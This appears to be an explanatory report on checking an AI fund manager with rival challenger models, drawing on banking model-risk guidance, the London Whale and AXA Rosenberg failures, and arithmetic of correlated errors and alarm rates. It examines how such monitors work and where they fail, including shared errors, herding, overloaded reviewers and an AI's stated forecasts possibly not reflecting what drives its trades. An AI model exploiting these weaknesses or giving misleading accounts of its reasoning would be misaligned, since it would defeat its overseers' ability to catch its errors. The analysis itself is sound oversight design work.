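# Champion-challenger models built by rival teams to check an AI fund manager

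## What is a champion-challenger arrangement, and why use one for an AI fund manager?

In a champion-challenger arrangement, an organisation runs two or more decision models on the same task at the same time. It carries out the decisions of one model, the champion, and usually does not act on those of the others, the challengers. Lenders have worked this way for decades. In the mid-1980s FICO, the American credit-scoring company, launched a credit-management system that runs champion-challenger tests, according to FICO's *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*.

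This section uses "model" as the FDIC (2024), a US bank supervisor, does, for any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. A model has three parts, which take in data and assumptions, process them and report the result. This definition covers both a lender's scorecard and an AI system that reads company accounts and proposes trades.

Could a country use the same arrangement to check an AI system that manages its public investment fund, when the system is better at investing than its human auditors? There is no known published example of a fund doing this. Most of the evidence therefore comes from banking, software engineering, research teams and tests of AI models, and it only partly applies to investing.

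### A contest or a check

People use the phrase "champion-challenger" for two purposes. One is a contest to find a better model. A bank leaves most of its customers under the current rule, the champion, and sends a small share, under 10% in FICO's description, to a challenger. To test how generous credit limits should be, for example, the bank waits until enough customers have repaid or defaulted, compares profits, and promotes the challenger if it has clearly done better. Keeping the share small limits the damage if the new rule is bad. FICO's *Adaptive Control* says real customers are needed because only live transactions can show which approach works better. A safer version puts no customers at risk. ModelOp's *Champion-Challenger Testing*, a software vendor's glossary entry, describes challengers that run on live data in parallel without changing users' results, which engineers call shadow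 mode.

The other job is to check the model already in use. FICO's *Model Risk 101* assigns champion-challenger tests to a bank's "second line of defense", the risk managers who oversee the business, and recommends them alongside a yearly independent validation. Greg Kirczenow, who directs AI model risk management at the Royal Bank of Canada, told RBC Borealis in an interview that the principle is to motivate one group of experts to check the work of another. He thinks this second review becomes more valuable as models get more complex. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

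A fund that wants to know whether its AI manager is making mistakes needs a challenger that other people have built from the ground up. FICO defines a challenger as the current strategy with one change, such as a looser lending criterion. That design suits a contest, because any difference in results has a known cause, but it is close to useless as a check, since a near-copy of the champion will repeat nearly all of the champion's errors.

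The two jobs also differ in timing. A contest can take months to produce a winner, while a check must be finished before the trade goes through. A challenger that would lose the contest may still be useful as a check if it is sometimes right when the champion is wrong. From here on, "challenger" means a separately built model used as a check, whose trades nobody carries out.

### The example fund

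Suppose an AI system, the champion, manages a national fund of $1 trillion. That size is realistic, since Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the biggest sovereign wealth fund, holds more than $2 trillion, according to Observer's *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps* (2026). Two rival teams each build and run a challenger. These teams do not answer to the people who built the champion, and they gain nothing from making the champion look good. A review office staffed by humans oversees the arrangement. It examines the differences between the models and can delay, reduce or stop a decision, but it does not pick investments.

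The champion makes 1,000 material decisions a year, or about four each trading day. A decision is material if it is large enough that a mistake would matter to the fund as a whole. The count excludes the routine orders that follow from each decision, because human reviewers could check only a tiny fraction of them. Norway's fund, for example, handles 49 million transactions a year, 98% of them automated, according to *Strategy 28*, the 2026 to 2028 plan from Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund.

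### One decision, from data to review

Suppose the decision is how to divide the fund between shares and bonds for the coming year. (In Norway, the finance ministry settles most of this in advance by setting a benchmark, and the managers may deviate from it only slightly.) Four terms describe how a model reaches an answer.

A **portfolio weight** is the fraction of the fund's money in a given asset. Norway's benchmark has weights of 70% in shares and 30% in bonds. In a $1 trillion fund, each percentage point is $10 billion.

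A **return forecast** is an estimate of what an asset will earn over some period. Forecasting returns is the part of the process closest to what most people think of as investing skill.

A **risk model** estimates how widely returns may swing and which assets tend to fall together. The usual measure of the swing is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. A volatility of 20% means, very roughly, that the return lands within 20 percentage points of its average in two years out of three.

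An **optimiser** is a program that takes the forecasts and the risk estimates and searches for the weights that offer the best trade-off between them, within the fund's limits. With only two assets the search reduces to a line of algebra. Call the weight in shares w, the forecast of how much more shares will earn than bonds m, the volatility of shares s, and the fund's dislike of risk k. Treat bonds as riskless, to keep things simple. The optimiser then maximises the expected gain minus a penalty for risk:

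w × m − (k/2) × w² × s²

The best weight is w = m / (k × s²). With a forecast (m) of 4.2%, a volatility (s) of 20% and k set at 1.5, that gives 0.042 / (1.5 × 0.04), or 70% in shares. A real optimiser does a similar calculation for thousands of assets at once.

For this decision, the champion and both challengers receive the same data, frozen at the same moment: prices, accounts, economic statistics, the fund's current holdings and its limits. Without the freeze, two answers might differ only because one model had received later news. Each model then proposes a portfolio without access to the others' proposals. The figures below are invented, and the last row shows a second way Challenger B might have reached its answer.

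| Model | Forecast extra return on shares | Estimated volatility | Weight in shares | Money in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 4.2% | 20% | 70% | $700 billion |
| Challenger A | 4.14% | 20% | 69% | $690 billion |
| Challenger B | 3.6% | 20% | 60% | $600 billion |
| Challenger B, other route | 4.2% | 21.6% | 60% | $600 billion |

Challenger B's forecast is only 0.6 percentage points lower than the champion's, but its portfolio has $100 billion less in shares. Optimisers can magnify small differences in this way. In the last row, Challenger B agrees with the champion about returns and differs slightly about risk, but ends up with the same portfolio it had before. Comparing only the final weights would show that the two models differ, but not whether they disagree about returns or risk, so the fund should record the forecasts and risk estimates as well.

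That is harder to get from a modern AI system, which may go from data to proposed trades without passing through such separate stages. The fund could require it to output forecasts anyway, but those forecasts might not be what drives its trades.

A measured difference between the champion's output and a challenger's is a divergence, and a divergence large enough to trigger a review is an alarm. Challenger A's one-point divergence would probably not raise an alarm, but Challenger B's ten-point divergence would. Based on the figures in the first three rows, the difference between the yearly returns of the champion's portfolio and Challenger B's would have a volatility of 2 percentage points. For comparison, the Norwegian mandate caps the expected volatility of the whole fund's deviation from its benchmark at 1.25 points, and at the end of 2025 it stood at 0.37, according to Norges Bank Investment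 Management's *Strategy 25 close out report*.

So the decision goes to the review office. Its staff examine the inputs and intermediate estimates, question both teams, and then approve, shrink, postpone or block the trade. They do not automatically adopt Challenger B's portfolio, because Challenger B may be the model that made the mistake. If no alarm sounds, the champion's decision goes ahead as proposed.

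### Why a public fund might want this

Auditors don't need any talent for investing to confirm that the fund owns what it claims to own, that the weights add up to 100% and that the trades stayed within the limits. But they cannot judge whether 4.2% is a better forecast than 3.6%. If the champion is more able than they are, asking it to explain its decisions may not help much either, since a fluent justification of a bad decision can look just like a fluent justification of a good one.

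An AI fund manager's auditors could wait for its results, but returns are slow and noisy evidence. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norges Bank Investment Management, told parliament in May 2026 that the fund had just trailed its benchmark for the third year in a row, though it had beaten the benchmark by 0.24 percentage points a year since its inception. Tangen (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, attributed the recent shortfall mainly to property. If an AI manager had the same three years of returns, its auditors could not tell from those alone whether it was faulty or unlucky.

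For an investor of this size, catching an error before a trade is also worth much more than catching it a year later, because the fund's own trades may push the price up as it buys and down as it sells. Observer raised the possibility that a Norwegian retreat from American technology shares could help set off the sell-off the fund was trying to escape, though the fund's deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, rejects the idea that it is too big to diversify. The citizens who own a national fund also cannot easily move their money if they lose faith in its manager, as a private client could.

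Auditors can't judge whether a portfolio is good, but if a rival model of similar skill produces a second one, they may be able to find out why the two differ by $100 billion. The cause could be a stale price, a company counted twice or a tax rule that one team has misread, and a careful person can verify such things without being able to manage a trillion dollars. But it could equally be a difference of judgement about inflation over the next decade, which nobody can settle in time for the trade. The method also offers no protection when all three models make the same mistake, because there is then no difference to investigate. The case for rival models therefore depends on their errors differing often enough, and on the review office being able to explain enough of the differences it finds.

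### How far public funds relied on AI in 2025 and 2026

Norway's fund is among the keenest users of AI, but AI still mostly advises people there. Norges Bank Investment Management reported at the end of 2025 that, since 2023, its staff had used AI models to research companies, test the reasoning behind proposed investments, predict changes to share indices and generate signals for investment decisions. Since 2025 it has also used large language models to screen companies for links to forced labour, corruption or fraud on the day they enter the portfolio, and RTÉ reports that it sold some holdings as a result. People review the findings before any investment decision, according to Sky News Arabia's *صندوق الثروة النرويجي*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The managers write in *Strategy 28* that they are "all-in on AI", but that technology will augment their judgement, not replace it. Stian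 Kirkeberg, the fund's head of machine learning, expects AI agents to make some limited decisions eventually, with people monitoring them. Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026), which carries Reuters' account, reports that officials are holding off because the tools still make errors. Tangen named the use of AI to analyse when to trade as one exception to the rule that people decide.

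Other funds are at a similar point or further back. Invesco (2026) interviewed investment staff at 90 sovereign wealth funds and 54 central banks. Among the wealth funds, 72% cited research and the synthesis of information as a use of AI, while portfolio construction and trade execution were far less common uses in both groups. According to InvestorDaily's *Sovereign funds tiptoe the AI tightrope*, the share of institutions using AI somewhere in the investment process rose from 33% in 2024 to 69%. One Asia-Pacific fund told Invesco that its domestic share portfolio, which is guided by machine learning, was doing well. South Korea's National Pension Service is starting smaller, with a tool for analysing currencies that it will assess before using AI more widely, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI institute, National Pension Service join forces to manage retirement funds* (2026). The closest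 thing to the champion imagined here is a new private hedge fund described in The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*, also relaying Bloomberg, in which AI agents choose the shares and the timing but people set the limits and approve the trades.

Norges Bank Investment Management's plans to 2028 do not include rival AI models as a check, although it wants "mechanisms to challenge consensus thinking" among its human managers. Invesco's chapter on AI does not describe any either. A fund could be using such models without disclosing it.

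## How do lenders and trading firms use rival models?

Lenders use rival models mainly to find better ways to choose customers. In trading firms, a second team prices the traders' positions so that the traders cannot overstate their own results. European bank supervisors have many banks run their models on the same portfolios, then question the banks whose results differ markedly from the rest. These practices predate today's AI systems, and their designers were not thinking of a machine more capable than its checkers. They do provide a record of what happens after two models disagree.

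### Credit scoring

To test a challenger, a lender first writes down its current strategy, which consists of a scoring model and the rules that turn a score into a decision. For example, the lender might approve every applicant who scores above 620, and the challenger might apply the same rule to scores from a different model. The lender's software then randomly sends about one in twenty applicants to the challenger, which decides whether they get the loan.

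Lenders have to assign applicants to the champion or the challenger at random because the two groups might otherwise differ in ways that have nothing to do with the models. If branch managers chose who went to the challenger, they might send customers they already trusted, and the challenger would look good whatever its merits. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

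The lender then waits for results. FICO lists profitability, costs and accuracy among the things to monitor. Default rates alone would mislead, because a strategy can cut defaults simply by rejecting more applicants. Profit per applicant is a fairer measure. It counts each rejected applicant as zero profit, so a strategy scores lower if it rejects people who would have been profitable.

Some invented numbers show why the wait can be long. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 5,000 of them go to the challenger, and both strategies approve 60%. A year later, 4.0% of the champion's 57,000 borrowers have defaulted, against 3.4% of the challenger's 3,000. The standard error of that difference, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is

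√(0.040 × 0.960 / 57,000 + 0.034 × 0.966 / 3,000)

or about 0.34 percentage points. The observed gap of 0.6 points is less than twice that, and two equally good strategies would show a gap at least as large about 8% of the time. Most lenders would want more evidence. With four times as many applicants the standard error would halve, and the same gap would be hard to put down to luck.

FICO likewise recommends, in general terms, enlarging a small test or running it for longer. The full effect of a lending decision can take months or years to appear, according to FICO, so lenders often test several challengers at once. They can also run a new strategy on historical data first to decide whether to test it live. A winning challenger then faces new challengers. However, lenders don't learn how the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

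FICO's TRIAD, a product from the mid-1980s, automated this cycle for managing existing credit accounts. FICO calls such products adaptive control systems, an engineering term for controllers, such as some autopilots, that adjust their own settings as conditions change. A lender's version adjusts more slowly, and people design the alternatives. FICO, which sells TRIAD, says lenders around the world use it, but its evidence of the benefits is thin. It reports that BMO, a Canadian bank, became 50% more efficient after adopting FICO's platform, thanks partly to a "champion/challenger mindset". That figure doesn't separate the effect of the testing from that of replacing an old computer system.

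A public fund could not copy the random split. A lender makes many thousands of small decisions, and one borrower's default usually has little to do with another's. The example fund makes 1,000 large decisions a year about a single portfolio. Sending 5% of them to a challenger would yield 50 results, and most of those might go wrong together if share prices fell that year. The split would also put public money behind a model built to check the champion.

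### What US supervisors asked of banks in 2011

Bank supervisors have written more than anyone about using a second model as a check. For 15 years the main American text was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how many investments would fall together in a crash, and too few independent people had questioned those models.

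OCC (2011) divided model validation into three jobs: judging whether the design makes sense, monitoring the model while the bank uses it, and comparing its forecasts with what later happened. Monitoring includes benchmarking, in which the bank compares the model's inputs and outputs with estimates from elsewhere, such as a vendor's credit model or data from credit bureaux. For a model that prices securities, the benchmark may be a more accurate model that takes too long to run every day.

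The supervisors also said that a discrepancy should lead the bank to investigate its source, its size, and whether it falls within the range expected from that comparison. A discrepancy does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is only "an alternative prediction" and the difference may come from its data or methods. A good match counts in the model's favour, but the bank should be careful not to take "a false degree of comfort" from it.

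In the example fund, Challenger B proposed holding $100 billion less in shares than the champion did. Under the 2011 approach, the review office would have to find out why, and the gap would not count against the champion until it did. Challenger A's answer of 69% would be mild evidence for the champion's 70%, but weaker if both teams had bought their economic forecasts from the same supplier.

The fund would need a record of past comparisons to know how large a gap to expect between models. A ten-point gap is alarming if two models usually land within two points of each other, but routine if they usually differ by eight. The fund would therefore have to run its challengers in shadow mode for some time before it could interpret the gaps.

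The 2011 guidance also covers overrides, where staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. The supervisors wanted banks to record the reasons for each override and track how it turned out. If staff override a model often, or if their overrides keep improving the results, the model probably needs rebuilding. A fund could keep the same record for its review office. If the office halved one of the champion's trades, the fund could later estimate what the full trade would have earned and compare that with what the smaller trade earned. One case would prove almost nothing, but a few hundred might show whether the office's interventions help.

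If validators found significant deficiencies in a model, the supervisors expected the bank to fix them before using it, or to use it only under very tight constraints. If a bank could not validate a model beforehand, perhaps because it had too little data, they expected it to record that fact and add other controls. An AI manager with only a few years of results would probably be in that position for a long time.

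### The 2026 replacement and the gap it left for AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, also published as the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The OCC announced the change in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew its handbook on the subject and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

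| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Part of routine monitoring, with advice on how to read a match or a discrepancy | One mention, as an option when a model's theory is hard to assess |
| Validators | Generally people who neither build nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its importance |
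| Generative and agentic AI | No specific provision | Out of scope |

The agencies kept effective challenge as a principle but dropped the detailed advice on benchmarking. In the one remaining mention, they write that for some models, comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them. A large AI system that manages a fund is a good example, since there may be no theory of its investment decisions for a validator to read.

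The change on independence is smaller than it looks. In 2011 the supervisors already wrote that independence is "not an end in itself" and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes. In 2026 they still list conflicts of interest between model developers and validators as something for banks to manage. But a bank that wanted to put its validators inside the development team would find the new text less restrictive, and that arrangement would be a poor model for a public fund's rival teams.

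The new guidance also has little force. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The article in American Banker is sceptical about how much this changes in practice. It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule. It predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they challenge their models.

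For an AI fund manager, the most important part of the guidance is its exclusion of generative AI, which produces text, code and similar output, and agentic AI, which takes actions with little human direction. The agencies left both out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does cover other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that predicts defaults. The champion in the example, which reads company accounts and proposes trades, would almost certainly fall outside it, so a bank with such a system has to work out its own controls. The American Banker article accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly, but objects that the agencies removed them without replacing them.

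The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on how banks use AI and manage its risks, but they do not appear to have published it by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has issued its own request, but it is about how the FDIC examines banks' computer systems. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, that request mentions agentic AI as one of several emerging threats.

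The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC now uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law called artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), no federal bank regulator had released a framework specifically for AI before.

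OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program with permission to make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. By that standard, an AI system whose trades go through automatically unless someone objects would need some of the strictest controls.

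The framework lists independent challenge among the ways a bank can show that its controls work. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the most consequential or autonomous uses may need independent challenge more often. Human reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, and they may not provide effective oversight if they must approve too many actions too quickly. The example fund's review office would face that problem if its challengers flagged, say, half of the champion's 1,000 decisions.

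Greenberg Traurig also mentions tests in which one language model grades another's output. This is cheaper than building a full challenger, but the champion's answer may influence the grader, which doesn't have to produce its own answer first as a challenger does.

None of this is binding. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. The OCC suggests only that some principles from the older guidance "may be instructive" for AI, with the degree of independence adapted to the use. A public investment fund is not a bank, so it would be adopting these ideas by choice.

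### Pricing the same positions twice

Some contracts that banks trade have no public price. For example, a contract that pays out if a group of companies defaults may trade only a few times a day, between dealers who quote different prices. At the end of each day, the trader who holds the contract records its value, called a mark. The bank judges traders on the profit calculated from these marks.

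Traders therefore have a reason to value their positions optimistically. To counter this, banks use independent price verification, in which a separate team values the same positions from other evidence, such as brokers' quotes, recent trades and commercial pricing services. If the two values differ by more than a set tolerance, the team questions the trader and can change the trader's valuation. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, wants a unit independent of the dealing room to verify prices at least once a month.

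Checking a current price is easier than checking an investment forecast because some evidence of the price is already available, whereas no broker can quote what shares will earn over the next ten years. Even so, in one well-known failure, an independent check was formally in place but achieved very little.

In 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press nicknamed one of its traders the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. A US Senate subcommittee investigated and published its findings in March 2013.

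The unit had normally recorded its positions near the midpoint between dealers' buying and selling prices. Early in 2012, as losses grew, its traders began to record prices nearer the favourable end of that range. For example, if dealers will buy a contract at 99.8 and sell it at 100.2, the midpoint is 100. A trader who records 100.2 is still within the range, but on a $10 billion position the difference is $20 million. According to the subcommittee, a junior trader kept a spreadsheet of the gap between the unit's marks and the midpoints, and by the middle of March the gap had reached $432 million.

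JPMorgan had a control group that tested these prices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later found that the group was understaffed and poorly supervised. The group checked whether each price fell within a tolerance, but every price can pass that test even when nearly all of them lean in the same direction. A fund that relied only on alarms for large disagreements between models would have the same weakness. If the champion put two percentage points more of the fund in shares than both challengers every month, the pattern would deserve a review even if no single decision triggered one.

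The banks on the other side of the trades noticed first. In April 2012 they disputed the unit's valuations, and the disputed sums peaked at $690 million. JPMorgan's own investment bank traded similar contracts and took its midpoints from an outside pricing service. In May the bank's deputy chief risk officer told the Chief Investment Office to use that method too, and the disputes faded. Yet an internal review that month concluded that the earlier marks had been consistent with industry practice because they lay within the dealers' range. The bank cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million only in July, after reviewing emails and recorded calls that cast doubt on the traders' good faith.

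Two risk models also diverged at the same unit. Value at risk is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, here on about one day in twenty. In January 2012 the unit's value at risk helped push the whole bank over its limit. The bank then switched the unit to a new model, and the figure fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million for the same portfolio.

The bank treated the lower figure as an improvement. Its own task force later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as its author had intended. Because the sum is twice the average, the mistake probably halved the volatility estimate. A reviewer who had asked why two models differed by a factor of two might have found the mistake in an afternoon. But the people who wanted the new model also wanted the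 lower figure, and the bank's model reviewers approved the model in a hurry.

### An error in a fund manager's code

The closest case to the example fund is AXA Rosenberg, an American investment firm that used a computer model to choose its shares. The model had the same kinds of parts as the one described earlier, including a risk model and an optimiser. In February 2011 the SEC published an order describing how an error arose in the link between the two.

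The firm had revised its risk model in 2007. Some risk figures now reached the optimiser as decimals and others as percentages, so a risk of 5% might arrive as 0.05 or as 5. The code failed to convert them all to the same form. As a result, the optimiser gave too little weight to some risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to a single industry, and built portfolios riskier than the firm intended.

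Nobody noticed the error for about two years, including the worst of the financial crisis. Clients could see poor returns, but these were widespread in 2008. In June 2009, an employee found the error while working on a newer version of the risk model whose results did not match the old one's, in effect an accidental champion-challenger comparison.

After the error was discovered, a senior official, whom the SEC later identified as the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, told colleagues to keep quiet about it and put off fixing it. The firm corrected the error later that year without telling clients, and meanwhile blamed the model's weak performance on market volatility. It informed the SEC in March 2010, after learning that an inspection was coming, and told its clients in April. This was roughly three years after the error entered the code and ten months after the concealment began. The SEC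 put the losses at about $217 million across more than 600 portfolios. The firm repaid that sum and paid a $25 million penalty.

A rival team might have caught the error sooner. If it had written its own optimiser, it would have been unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place, so its portfolios would probably have differed from the first day. It is less certain that anyone would have recognised the difference as an error, because separately built models differ for many legitimate reasons. However, a careful auditor could have confirmed that the figures were in the wrong units.

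### Comparing models across a whole industry

A bank in the European Union can, with permission, use its own models to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. Capital is expensive, so every bank would prefer a low number. Supervisors cannot rebuild each model, so under a 2013 directive they compare the models with one another.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervision, designs portfolios to compare banks' models. In the market risk exercise, it describes a set of imaginary positions, and each bank enters them into its own model and reports the result. Because every bank values and measures the same positions, differences in their real holdings cannot explain differences in their results. For credit risk, banks report their estimates for common sets of borrowers or loans.

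The EBA measures the spread of the answers with a ratio. It lines up the banks' results from lowest to highest and takes the values a quarter and three quarters of the way along, Q1 and Q3. The dispersion is then

(Q3 − Q1) / (Q3 + Q1)

If those two values are €15 million and €25 million, the dispersion is 10/40, or 25%. The measure excludes the most extreme answers, which makes sense when describing the group. Supervisors look at those answers separately because they may need to question the banks that gave them.

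The spread between models' results can be very large. In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of a similar test, in which 15 international banks measured the risk of the same imaginary portfolios. For the most diversified one, the capital requirement ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Some of that gap came from supervisors, who can order a bank to multiply its model's result by a higher number. Much of the rest came from defensible modelling choices, such as how many years of historical data to use.

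The directive requires supervisors to investigate when a bank's results differ greatly from those of most of its peers, or when banks' approaches have so little in common that their results vary widely. Supervisors must order a correction if a bank's approach clearly understates the capital it needs and differences in the underlying risks do not explain the shortfall. An unusual result is therefore a reason to investigate but not enough to require a correction, much as in the American guidance of 2011.

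The legislators also required in the directive that corrective measures not push banks towards standard or preferred methods, create the wrong incentives or cause herd behaviour. A bank that expects trouble whenever it stands out can avoid it by moving its model towards the average. If every bank does this, supervisors see agreement even though the estimates are no more accurate. The EU exercise is particularly exposed to this problem because banks can see how they compare with the rest. A fund could reduce the problem by keeping each team's answers hidden from the other teams, but a team that had to defend itself after every alarm would soon raise fewer alarms.

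### Who can act on a divergence

In each of these practices, someone has to act on the difference once it appears. Lenders have the simplest arrangement, because they agree in advance what counts as a win and then promote the winning model. The EU's supervisors have legal powers over the banks they question. At JPMorgan, the valuations came into line when a senior risk officer ordered it, weeks after counterparties had begun to complain. The employee at AXA Rosenberg had found and understood a real error, but could not make the firm fix it or tell its clients.

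The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), which reproduces the American text of 2011, divides effective challenge into incentives, competence and influence. AXA Rosenberg had a competent employee in the right place but lacked the incentives and influence. The reputations of that employee's superiors rested on the model, and the employee had no obvious way around them. JPMorgan's price-testing group fell short on competence as well, because it did not have the staff to handle such a large and complicated portfolio.

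The FDIC also explains that people who use a model are unreliable critics of it because they tend to question results that hurt them and accept favourable ones. JPMorgan's switch to a lower estimate of risk fits that description well. In a public fund, the finance ministry might be just as slow to question an AI manager that reported high returns, particularly if the government had already planned to spend them.

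A review office would therefore need the power to delay a trade without first asking the people who run the champion, and the rival teams would need a way to report to someone outside the fund, such as a parliamentary auditor. The office might still not use its powers. The OCC suggested in 2011 that validators can show their influence by pointing to cases in which a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of their work. A fund could similarly publish how many of the champion's trades the review office shrank, postponed or blocked each year. If the challengers had raised hundreds of alarms and the office had changed no trades, the champion might have been right every time, but the fund's owners would have good reason to ask whether the office was able to overrule the champion.

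## What does a disagreement between two competent models reveal?

The fund needs to know how many false alarms are normal before it can tell whether a review office that changes few trades is too timid. Simple arithmetic gives that number for questions with a right answer. It is harder to estimate for portfolios, because two good ones can look very different.

### Questions with a right answer

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company makes tobacco products. The champion gets such questions wrong with probability e1 and the challenger with probability e2. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one model's errors tell you nothing about the other's. It rises towards 1 as they increasingly fail on the same cases. The chance that both are wrong is

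P(both wrong) = e1 × e2 + ρ × √(e1 × (1 − e1) × e2 × (1 − e2))

The first term is the chance that two unrelated errors coincide. The second follows from the definition of a correlation. If each model scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the covariance of the two scores is P(both wrong) − e1 × e2. Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations, √(e1 × (1 − e1)) and √(e2 × (1 − e2)), gives ρ, and rearranging gives the formula.

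If both models get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same wrong answer and no alarm sounds. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so:

Catch rate = 1 − P(both wrong) / e1

Alarm rate = e1 + e2 − 2 × P(both wrong)

Alarm precision = (e1 − P(both wrong)) / alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of the champion's errors on which the challenger disagrees. The alarm rate is the share of all decisions on which the two models differ. It equals the sum of their error rates, e1 and e2, minus twice the rate of shared errors, because e1 and e2 each include those errors. Alarm precision is the share of disagreements in which the champion is wrong.

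If each model is wrong on 5% of decisions and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.25%. Over the example fund's 1,000 decisions a year, the champion makes 50 errors, and the challenger disagrees on 47.5 of them, a catch rate of 95%. But the challenger also makes 47.5 errors on decisions the champion gets right. The review office therefore receives 95 alarms, on 9.5% of decisions, and the champion is wrong in half of them.

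An alarm raises the chance that the champion is wrong from 5% to 50%, which is easily enough to justify a review. It gives no hint about which model to believe. For two equally accurate models, precision is 50% whatever the correlation, because each is equally likely to be the one at fault. (A challenger that errs more often than the champion would push precision below half.)

Correlation between the two models' errors lowers the share of the champion's errors that the office catches. If ρ were 0.5, the catch rate would fall to 47.5%, and the office would receive about 48 alarms a year instead of 95. Half of them would still be real, so the office couldn't tell from the alarms that it was now missing most of the champion's errors. How correlated real models' errors are has to be measured.

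A second challenger helps to identify which model is wrong. Suppose all three models are wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated. When both challengers disagree with the champion, the champion is wrong 95% of the time. When only one disagrees, the champion is wrong 5% of the time, the same as before any check. This calculation depends heavily on the errors being unrelated, because agreement from a challenger that tends to repeat the champion's mistakes is weak evidence that the champion is right.

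### Two portfolios can both be reasonable

In the earlier example, the champion wanted 70% of the fund in shares and Challenger B wanted 60%. Assume that the champion's forecast and its estimate of risk are exactly right. Holding 60% would then be a mistake, but how costly would it be? Under the optimiser's formula, the loss is

(k/2) × s² × (difference in weights)²

or 0.75 × 0.04 × 0.01, which is 0.03% of the fund a year after allowing for risk. On $1 trillion that is $300 million. It is a lot of money, but the difference between the two portfolios' returns would typically swing by about $20 billion a year. Even on the champion's own assumptions, Challenger B's portfolio is nearly as good.

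Nobody could establish that the champion's assumptions were right, either. If shares have an annual volatility of 20%, a century of returns gives an estimate of their average annual return with a standard error of 20% / √100, or 2 percentage points. The two models' forecasts differ by 0.6 points, so a century of data would be consistent with both.

The formulas above are therefore too optimistic for portfolios, because they assume that every alarm involves an error. Suppose that, on top of the 95 alarms in the example, the models differ widely on another 200 decisions where both portfolios are reasonable. The review office now has 295 alarms, and the champion is wrong in 47.5 of them. Precision has dropped from 50% to 16%, although neither model has become less accurate. One small advantage with portfolios is that two models can both be wrong by different amounts, so some shared failures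 still raise an alarm.

### Four ways to reach the same number

Challenger B's 60% could have several causes. The details in this table are invented, but each produces the same $100 billion gap.

| Cause | How Challenger B might arrive at 60% | Can a reviewer show who is right? |
|---|---|---|
| Different data | It averages returns over a different period and forecasts 3.6% instead of 4.2% | Rarely, if both periods are sensible |
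| Different method | It gives recent months more weight and estimates volatility at 21.6% instead of 20% | Rarely, if both methods are standard |
| Different objective | It sets the fund's dislike of risk, k, at 1.75 instead of 1.5 | No, but the fund's owner can say which it wants |
| Plain error | It subtracts an allowance of 0.6 points for tax twice | Yes, by reading the code |

Freezing the data at the same moment removes only part of the first cause, because two teams with identical databases can still choose different years, drop different outliers or treat missing values differently. The American guidance of 2011 warned about the first two causes.

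The third cause is the easiest to prevent. The finance ministry can give all the teams the same value of k, or the same limit on losses. If it doesn't, the review office may spend days looking for a technical explanation when the teams' models differ only in how much risk they assume the country wants to take. An AI system may not have an explicit k, in which case the office would have to infer one from the system's past decisions.

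Only the fourth cause is an error in the ordinary sense. The best evidence on how common it is relative to the others comes from experiments in which many analysts receive the same data.

### What 164 finance teams did with the same data

A standard error measures only the uncertainty that comes from chance in the data. *Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld et al., 2024) describes a second kind of uncertainty, the nonstandard error, which is the spread in results among competent analysts who have the same data and the same question.

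To measure it, the organisers gave 164 research teams a record of 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. Each team wrote a short paper testing six hypotheses, one of which was that the market's efficiency had not changed over time. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) lists the teams' estimates in a later comparison with AI.

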